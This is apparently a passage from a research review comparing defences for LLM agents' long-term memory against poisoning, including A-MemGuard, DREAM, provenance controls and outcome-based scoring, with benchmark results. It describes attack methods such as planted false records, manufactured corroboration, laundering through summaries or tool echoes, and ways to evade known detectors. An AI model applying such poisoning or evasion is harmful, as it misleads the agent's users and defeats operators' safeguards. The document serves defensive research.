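| StrategyQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.09% → 33.33% | 80.00% → 62.00% | 28.00% → 38.00% |

A-MemGuard reduced attack success in every row, by widely varying amounts. In the original tests on EHRAgent with DPR, about 2% of attacks still succeeded at retrieval, compared with between 29% and 86% here. Accuracy mostly held steady or improved with DPR. With REALM and GPT-5.4-mini, it fell from 74.80% to 44.92% on eICU and from 47.27% to 18.27% on MIMIC-III.

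With GPT-5.4-mini, A-MemGuard cut the success rate of MINJA attacks from 90.71% to 14.44% on eICU, but only from 90.80% to 68.57% on StrategyQA. Accuracy fell by 11 points on eICU and 8 points on StrategyQA. An operator could not have predicted these results from the original paper, so it is worthwhile for operators to test a detector on their own agent.

### How DREAM judges a record

DREAM did better than A-MemGuard in the main comparison. But Liu and colleagues don't report precision or recall for the records DREAM suppresses, and judging by its rules, it may also suppress many sound ones.

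DREAM adds random noise to a record's embedding $v$ to get $\tilde{v}$, then calculates

$$R = \text{sim}(\tilde{v}, v) + p_{\text{ret}} + e^{2(\text{sim}(\tilde{v}, v) - 1)}$$

The first term is the similarity of the two embeddings. The second measures whether the changed embedding is closer to the original than to the average of the store. The paper calls the third term semantic coherence. A record is suspicious if its $R$ is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 21% of all records would be suspicious on each pass, even if none had been planted.

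As written, the rule that reduces the weight of suspicious records also applies to records that pass the check but have an outcome score of 0.5 or less. With the published settings for EHRAgent, a record with no successes and no suspicion would keep about 67% of its weight after one pass and 2% after ten. The paper's plots show sound records staying close to full weight, which suggests that their outcome scores started high or that the code differs from the formula. Record-level results would show whether rarely used sound records keep their weight.

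The paper's explanation of the score is also doubtful. The paper reports that similarity barely separates planted records from sound ones, and that coherence separates them much better. But coherence is calculated from similarity alone and always rises with it, so for the same noise both must rank the records in the same order.

DREAM also had an advantage in the comparison because of its settings. These differed for each agent and matched the values that scored best in a search over the same tasks. For example, the search tried 11 values of the basic decay rate on StrategyQA with GPT-5.4-mini, and the main comparison used the best one. Accuracy ranged from 31.20% to 61.20%, and only two values beat A-MemGuard's 47.00%. Choosing the settings on separate tasks would have given a fairer estimate.

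### Long delays

A corrupted record can sit in memory for months before anyone needs it. In MemSecBench, the later task and the repair both start from a copy of the memory as it stood just after the write. This makes systems easier to compare, but it leaves out the ordinary sessions in between, when the agent may merge, rewrite or contradict the record.

The sessions between planting an attack and triggering it can change the result considerably. In one MemForm experiment, the agent updated its policy after each experience. It took the attacker's action on 65.8% of requests when the last experience favoured that action, but on only 9.4% when the last experience favoured the correct one. A test that triggers the attack immediately after planting it may therefore overstate the danger for an agent that keeps learning.

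The effect also depends on how memory handles updates. When the update rule favoured recent experiences, the attack on the order of experiences succeeded 99.3% of the time with DeepSeek. The attack never succeeded when the agent processed all the experiences together.

To test a delay, a tester can plant a record, run a fixed number of ordinary sessions, check what remains of the record and then give the agent the task that needs it. HaluMem's conversations could supply the ordinary sessions, since they simulate 10 to 20 years of a user's life. The tester should report how detection changes with the number of sessions and how often the agent acts on the record before the detector flags it. If the detector scores outcomes, the simulation must also delay the results. For example, if finance takes 12 days to reverse a refund, a simulation that reports every failure immediately would make the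 detector look 12 days faster than it is.

### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows what a detector looks for can try to evade the detector. Deshmukh and colleagues tested three such attempts. Recall fell from 99% to 87% when the attacker spread out the times of the false records, to 73% when the records came from different writers, and to 47% when the attacker disguised the writers, times and context tags together.

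The slides treat this last attack as out of scope because its records no longer look coordinated and so resemble single planted records. But the agent can still retrieve several of these records together. An operator who cares about the harm would count those attacks, and the defence would miss more than half of them.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew DREAM's method could design records that stay stable when DREAM adds noise. They didn't test this, and they argue that it would take a much stronger attacker than current research considers. However, the paper gives the formulas, so an attacker could learn the method without access to the operator's system. Choosing suitable text would be easier if the agent used a public embedding model.

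In a fair test, the tester fixes the detector first, then gives the attacker a description of it and a set number of attempts. The tester should check whether each new record escapes detection and whether it still causes harm, because some changes that hide a record may also make the agent less likely to retrieve or follow it.

### Variation between runs

Two runs of the same test can end very differently. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on self-written memory, stores with the same starting mix could end almost clean or almost entirely false. Pan and colleagues tested the effect of order by shuffling all but the final experience five times. When the final experience favoured the attacker's action, the outcome changed between shuffles for 55.6% of requests. Their main results use a single random seed, so they don't measure how much a repeat would differ.

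Liu and colleagues average several runs but don't report how many or how much the results varied. Some of their results are hard to explain unless the runs varied widely. On eICU, removing the coherence term raised DREAM's end-to-end attack success rate from 2.14% to 77.00%, but removing the similarity term as well brought it back to 2.14%. The rate was also 2.14% at a decay setting of 0.6, 98.93% at 0.7 and 0.8, and 0.53% at 0.9. The defence may be that sensitive to its settings, but a few bad runs could produce the same pattern.

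The number of planted records also affects how precisely a test measures recall. A detector that finds 19 of 20 has a measured recall of 95%, but its true recall could be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%. If it finds 190 of 200, the range narrows to between about 91% and 98%. These ranges assume that the records are independent, so they wouldn't apply to 20 paraphrases of the 45-day note, which would be closer to a single test repeated 20 times.

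### What a credible report should state

- The rule for calling a record corrupted, the date and tasks it applies to, and who checked the labels.
- How the corrupted records entered memory, and how many were still there when the detector ran.
- The contamination ratio of the store and of the retrieved sets.
- Precision, recall and false-positive rate by record, with planted and benign errors reported separately.
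- How many clean examples set the threshold, and whether they were separate from the test data.
- Attack success and accuracy on normal tasks, with and without the detector.
- How many ordinary sessions passed before the agent used a corrupted record, and how late the outcome signals arrived.
- What the attacker knew about the detector, and how many attempts the attacker had.
- The number of runs and the spread of their results.
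- Any changes made to another team's defence.

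## How far these methods lag behind other defences, and why

The evidence suggests that outcome-based methods lag behind content screening and provenance controls, perhaps because those two draw on older work in computer security. The evidence is mixed for consistency checks, because A-MemGuard, an early defence built specifically for agent memory, is a consistency check, and at least five other teams have tested it.

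### Published systems

Two surveys from 2026 cover defences for agent memory, but neither counts them by the signal they use. Lin and colleagues sort defences by the stage of a record's life where they act. They report that defences at retrieval are the most developed, and that comparatively few methods remove corrupted records or restore an earlier memory.

Their discussion of defences names 16 research systems. Eight use provenance, access rights or limits on what the agent may do. Four compare retrieved texts or the answers those texts lead to. The other four use human review, the model's internal activity, patterns of messages between agents, or a search of stored text after an attack. None scores records by task results or replays tasks with records removed.

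*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers 116 papers, 18 of them on defences. Its part on memory defences names only A-MemGuard and SSGM, which both check consistency. Chu's search ended in April 2026, so it missed MemAudit and the replay method of Ahad and colleagues, which both appeared in May. The survey therefore understates how much outcome-based work now exists, but it suggests that this work started later than work on consistency checks.

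Even the usual categories of memory defence leave out methods that rely on outcomes. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of memory defences, groups them by whether they act when the agent writes a record, reads it or is about to act on it. Outcome-based methods act later, once the result of the action is known.

### Independent tests

Other teams' tests of A-MemGuard are mostly unfavourable. *MAFIA* (2026), which presents an attack through ordinary requests, tests A-MemGuard's official code on hospital records, with 103 requests in each of nine attack scenarios and four records retrieved per request. A-MemGuard flagged between 72% and 81% of the planted records but also between 41% and 48% of the sound ones, so a planted record was at most about twice as likely as a sound one to be flagged.

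In a much smaller test, Ahad and colleagues found that A-MemGuard caught 7 of 14 attacks and blocked 8 of 10 harmless cases. Most of the teams that tested A-MemGuard were presenting a new attack or a rival defence, which gave them a reason to look for its weaknesses. Still, their results give operators more evidence about A-MemGuard than they have about most other memory defences.

Outcome-based methods have had far fewer outside tests. Wang and colleagues adapted MemAudit for a comparison with their repair method, and a few security teams have used outcomes as one signal among several. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that checks an agent's output and reruns its code in an isolated environment before giving the record a trust score. Sunil and colleagues found that the trust threshold needed careful tuning,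 because a strict one could reject every record and a loose one missed subtle attacks. Their score also includes pattern analysis, so their results don't show how well the rerun would work by itself.

### Guidance and products

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes security guidance for companies that build agents. Its *Secure agent memory and state* describes five levels of maturity, from shared memory with no checks to a system regularly tested with simulated attacks. Level 2 requires separate memory for each user or session and basic format checks. Level 3 adds policy filters and "contextual grounding checks" on important outputs before the agent stores them. At level 4, the system verifies a cryptographic signature each time it reads a record.

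A grounding check is a consistency check that tests whether an output agrees with its source material, and AWS already sells one. It could catch the summariser's change from 30 days to 45 if it had the original summary to compare against. The guidance treats such errors as a danger in their own right and recommends isolating invented facts before they spread to other agents.

The guidance covers outcomes in less detail. AWS recommends keeping a history of memory versions for "forensic replay" after a suspected attack, but this page doesn't include advice to score records by the results they lead to. A company could meet every level in the guidance without linking a reversed refund to the note that led to the refund.

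### The four families compared

The table combines these findings with the costs and guarantees discussed below and in earlier sections.

| | Content screening | Provenance and access control | Consistency checks | Outcome-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published systems | Three of the five defences that Pan and colleagues tested | Eight of the 16 systems that Lin and colleagues name | Four of the 16 | None of the 16, though several have appeared since |
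| Independent tests | Several benchmarks | Few, often on another team's version | At least five teams on A-MemGuard | Very few |
| Formal guarantees | None for fixed filters against an attacker who adapts | Yes, if origin labels are correct | For some randomised votes, if few records are corrupted | Limits on estimation error, but none on harm |
| Cost per decision | Microseconds for rules, about 2 seconds for a model judge | Microseconds, plus some user confirmations | From no model calls to nine or more | Almost nothing for a running score, many reruns for replay |
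| Guidance and products | Yes | Yes | Yes, as grounding checks | Version history for replay, but no scoring |
| Benign contamination | Only if the text looks wrong | Only if the source is untrusted | Yes, with sound material for comparison | Yes, if someone notices the bad result |

The entry on guarantees for content screening comes from a proof in *SMSR*. The proof covers any filter that judges records by their content and always makes the same decision for the same record and request. It assumes that an attacker can write fluent text that scores as similar to a request as necessary. The proof shows that such an attacker can construct a record that passes the filter and still leads the model to a false claim.

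The proof does not rule out a randomised method. A vote among answers drawn from random parts of memory can have a guarantee if the number of corrupted records stays below a known limit. But a defence with a guarantee doesn't always stop more attacks. In *SMSR*'s tests, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against a consensus check similar to A-MemGuard, and 8.0% of the time against the certified defence.

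### Authority that depends on origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) makes the most complete case for provenance controls. It starts from a weakness that several defences share: an attacker can make an untrusted record look trustworthy while keeping its harmful effect. Louck calls this laundering and describes three forms.

- **Summarisation:** the agent rewrites an outside claim as a note of its own.
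- **Tool echo:** a trusted tool returns text that the attacker supplied.
- **Manufactured corroboration:** the attacker plants several records that repeat a claim, so that it appears to have independent support.

Louck's defence labels each record by the channel it arrived through, and rewriting the record can't raise its label. If a customer's false claim arrives through an untrusted channel, the agent's summary of it remains untrusted too. Before a payment or similar action, the defence checks the value that matters, such as the recipient's account. If that value comes from an untrusted record, the agent may act only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action.

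Louck compared this class of defence with three others and with an undefended agent. Trust scoring rates a record by its appearance and by how many other records agree with it. Lineage follows the links from a record back to its sources. Capability control limits what untrusted data can do within a session, but assumes that stored memory is clean. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over eight models.

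| Defence | Direct attack | Manufactured corroboration | Average of the three forms of laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 61% | 68% |
| Trust scoring | 0% | 61% | 68% |
| Lineage | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| Capability control | 84% | 61% | 68% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 61% figures for trust scoring and capability control are derived from their averages, which equal the undefended agent's. Lineage withstood manufactured corroboration because the links to the untrusted sources remained, but it failed when summarisation or a tool echo hid them. Origin-bound authority stopped all 192 attempts of each kind, but from a sample of that size, the true success rate of each kind of attack could still be as high as 2%.

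#### What the test says about agreement

These results don't show that consistency checks fail in general. Louck's version of trust scoring lets the agent act if any one supporting record looks harmless, whatever the others contain, or if at least two records agree. Louck didn't test A-MemGuard, a comparison with an outside source, or any outcome-based method.

The origin-bound defence also relies on agreement when it requires two independent trusted sources to confirm a value. Without this step, attack success stayed at zero, but the agent completed only 77% of tasks instead of 96%. Checking consistency with trusted sources therefore let the agent use outside information.

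#### The guarantee and its limits

Louck tested the design with a model checker, a program that explores every state a small formal model can reach. The model had three memory slots, up to two sessions and a requirement for two confirmations. In all 3,270 reachable states, no untrusted record caused a consequential action without the required approval. A further machine check showed that no single step can break this rule. Extending the result to any number of records and sessions still relies partly on a manual argument.

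The guarantee depends on correct origin labels and independent trusted sources. When the attacker controlled two independent trusted sources in a smaller test, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring three confirmations brought the rate back to zero. The guarantee covers only consequential actions. If the refund agent tells a customer that the limit is 45 days but pays nothing, the defence may show where the claim came from but doesn't block the answer.

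The origin check took 1.3 microseconds per decision, while a language model that judged the content took about two seconds. This comparison leaves out the time users spend approving actions, and Louck notes that nobody has measured how often routine actions would have two trusted sources to confirm them.

#### Other provenance defences

Two further papers from 2026 take a similar approach. One of them, *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), signs each record and estimates how strongly earlier records influenced it. The paper proves that a record keeps an untrusted ancestor's label as long as every link between the two is strong enough. Each operation takes less than a millisecond.

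The difficulty is choosing a threshold for link strength, because each rewriting can lower the estimate. In one simulated case, the strength started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each step. By the fifth link it was about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.30 would catch the first four links and miss the fifth.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, present a defence that gives each claim no more authority than its least trusted source. It let through no unauthorised high-risk action, provided the platform's labels were correct. They also tested filters that read only the text of a summarised memory. On one set of cases, a content filter cut attack success from 93% to 20%, but also blocked half of the legitimate actions that users had confirmed. The filter had no effect on another set with more indirect wording.

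### Plain false statements

*Utility Under Attack* tests both screening and provenance on records that contain nothing suspicious except a false fact. The company behind Aegis, an open-source memory system, ran the tests on its own product. It used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answers are scattered through long chat histories. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges asserting a plausible wrong answer, in one attempt with no further tuning.

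The resulting 360 false records made up about 1.2% of the memory. They cut accuracy from 85% to 30%, removing about two-thirds of the memory's benefit. The agent retrieved 15 records per question, and on average three of them (20%) were planted, which was essentially all the false records written for each question.

Aegis screens each record in four stages before storing it, and the last stage uses a language model. It rejected none of the 360 false statements, though it caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test. The paper argues that any filter that checks only the text would also miss false statements.

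#### Why provenance ranking did not help

Aegis also ranks records by a weighted sum that includes their similarity to the question and the trust it places in their source. The company marked the planted records as untrusted and the genuine conversations as internal, a more trusted category. An untrusted record can still rank above an internal one if its advantage in similarity is larger than

$$\frac{w_t \times 0.7}{w_s}$$

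where $w_t$ is the weight on trust, $w_s$ is the weight on similarity and 0.7 is the difference in trust between the two categories. With the standard weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the limit is 0.175. The false records reused the wording of the questions and gained about 0.32, so they still ranked first for 87% of questions. Accuracy was 31.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from having no defence.

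Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the limit to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%, but it did so by excluding almost everything from untrusted sources. When the company tested the side effects by marking the genuine evidence as untrusted and planting nothing false, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% because the agent no longer retrieved the evidence for any question. An agent that learns a refund policy from a web page could likewise fail to retrieve it.

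In another version, about 19% of the memory was harmless material from untrusted sources. The higher trust weight raised accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0%, but none of that material contained an answer, so excluding it also removed distracting records. The paper proposes limiting how many retrieved records may come from untrusted sources instead of lowering all their scores, but the company hasn't built or tested this limit.

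The tests included no consistency check, although the retrieved records usually conflicted. In the version with the harmless untrusted material, the agent retrieved the true evidence for 99% of questions even without a defence, so a check for disagreement could have flagged the conflict. A majority vote might still have chosen the false answer, since three planted records agreed on it.

### Possible explanations for the lag

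The table lists seven possible reasons why consistency-based and outcome-based methods lag behind other defences. The middle column gives evidence that each problem exists. No study has tested whether these problems caused the lag, so every causal claim here is an inference.

| Explanation | Evidence | Status of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Late evidence | *MemAudit* begins only after someone has observed harm | Documented |
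| Few reliable outcome labels | Deletion based on a model's verdicts made two of three agents worse | Documented in experiments |
| Cost of replay | Investigating 50 failures can take thousands of runs | Calculated |
| Missing logs | Complete provenance is rare in published memory systems, according to Lin and colleagues | Documented |
| No guarantee | Proofs cover provenance controls and some votes, but not detection from outcomes | Documented |
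| Benchmarks built around planted text | Most tests plant records and score the agent's next answer or action | Documented |
| Separate research communities | Papers on outcome scores seldom include an attacker | Inferred from what the papers test |

The lack of a guarantee is a weak explanation for the lag, because developers widely use content filters that also lack one. The computation needed for replay doesn't explain much either, because researchers have rarely tested running scores against an attacker, even though keeping them takes almost no computation.

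Missing logs and scarce labels are probably greater obstacles for companies than for researchers. A research team can log everything its test agent reads, and benchmarks usually come with correct answers, but a company may have neither complete logs nor correct answers to check against.

Late evidence is harder to avoid, because a refund is reversed only after the agent has paid it, so the reversal can't help the agent decide whether to pay. This explains why security teams prefer methods that can stop an action, but not why they give so little attention to preventing later bad refunds.

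The design of benchmarks may explain some of that neglect. Pan and colleagues gave their defences the text of memories and, where necessary, the context of the task, but no independent record of where a memory came from or whether the event it described had happened. Gao and colleagues mainly compared ways to filter records before storage or retrieval. A method that learns from late results would need a long series of tasks with delayed feedback, which these tests don't provide. Chu found no benchmark that evaluates threats building up across sessions.

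Benchmarks that start with an empty memory can also distort the comparison. In a small test by Sunil and colleagues, an attack on a medical agent succeeded 62% of the time when memory was empty. With six correct records already in memory, two of them about the patient under attack, it succeeded less than 7% of the time. The test used only one pair of patient identifiers, but it suggests that ordinary correct records can protect an agent before any detector acts.

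Surveys also reflect the separation between security and performance research. Lin and colleagues compared their survey with nine earlier ones and found that none of the nine addressed benign contamination. Some defences against attackers do use outcomes, including DREAM and the one by Sunil and colleagues, so the separation isn't complete.

### The case that the lag is deserved

Giving outcome-based methods less attention may be reasonable. Preventing a false payment is better than investigating it afterwards, especially if the origin check that prevents it takes 1.3 microseconds and comes with a proof. An origin check also works on the first attempt, while a running score may need dozens of uses. It is unaffected by false complaints, which can mislead outcome scores, and by the kind of forged majority that defeated A-MemGuard in tests by Karamchandani and colleagues. An operator who can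 deploy only one defence for an agent that makes payments should probably control which records can authorise them.

The main reply is that provenance can't catch a trusted writer's honest error, such as the policy team's failure to remove an old 45-day rule. Under Louck's design, the agent could use that rule to approve a payment.

The origin-bound defence's response to the summariser's 45-day note is less clear. Louck lets records written by the agent inform an answer but not justify an action. Yet the published approval procedure stops only values that come from untrusted records, and the summariser worked from a trusted one. If the procedure applies as written, the refund goes through. A stricter rule would block the refund, but would also require confirmation whenever the agent relied on a correct note of its own.

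The proofs are therefore strong evidence of protection against a particular kind of attack, but they don't show how often agents act on honest mistakes. Comparing the note with the current policy page would catch both the summariser's error and the outdated rule. If the policy page itself is wrong, the first sign may be a reversed refund or a complaint, which only a method that uses outcomes can use.

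Building provenance first need not delay the other methods. Lin and colleagues argue that a system needs authenticated writes before it can keep reliable provenance, and reliable provenance before it can restore an earlier memory properly. Reliable provenance would also support consistency checks, but outcome-based methods would still need a log of retrievals and results.
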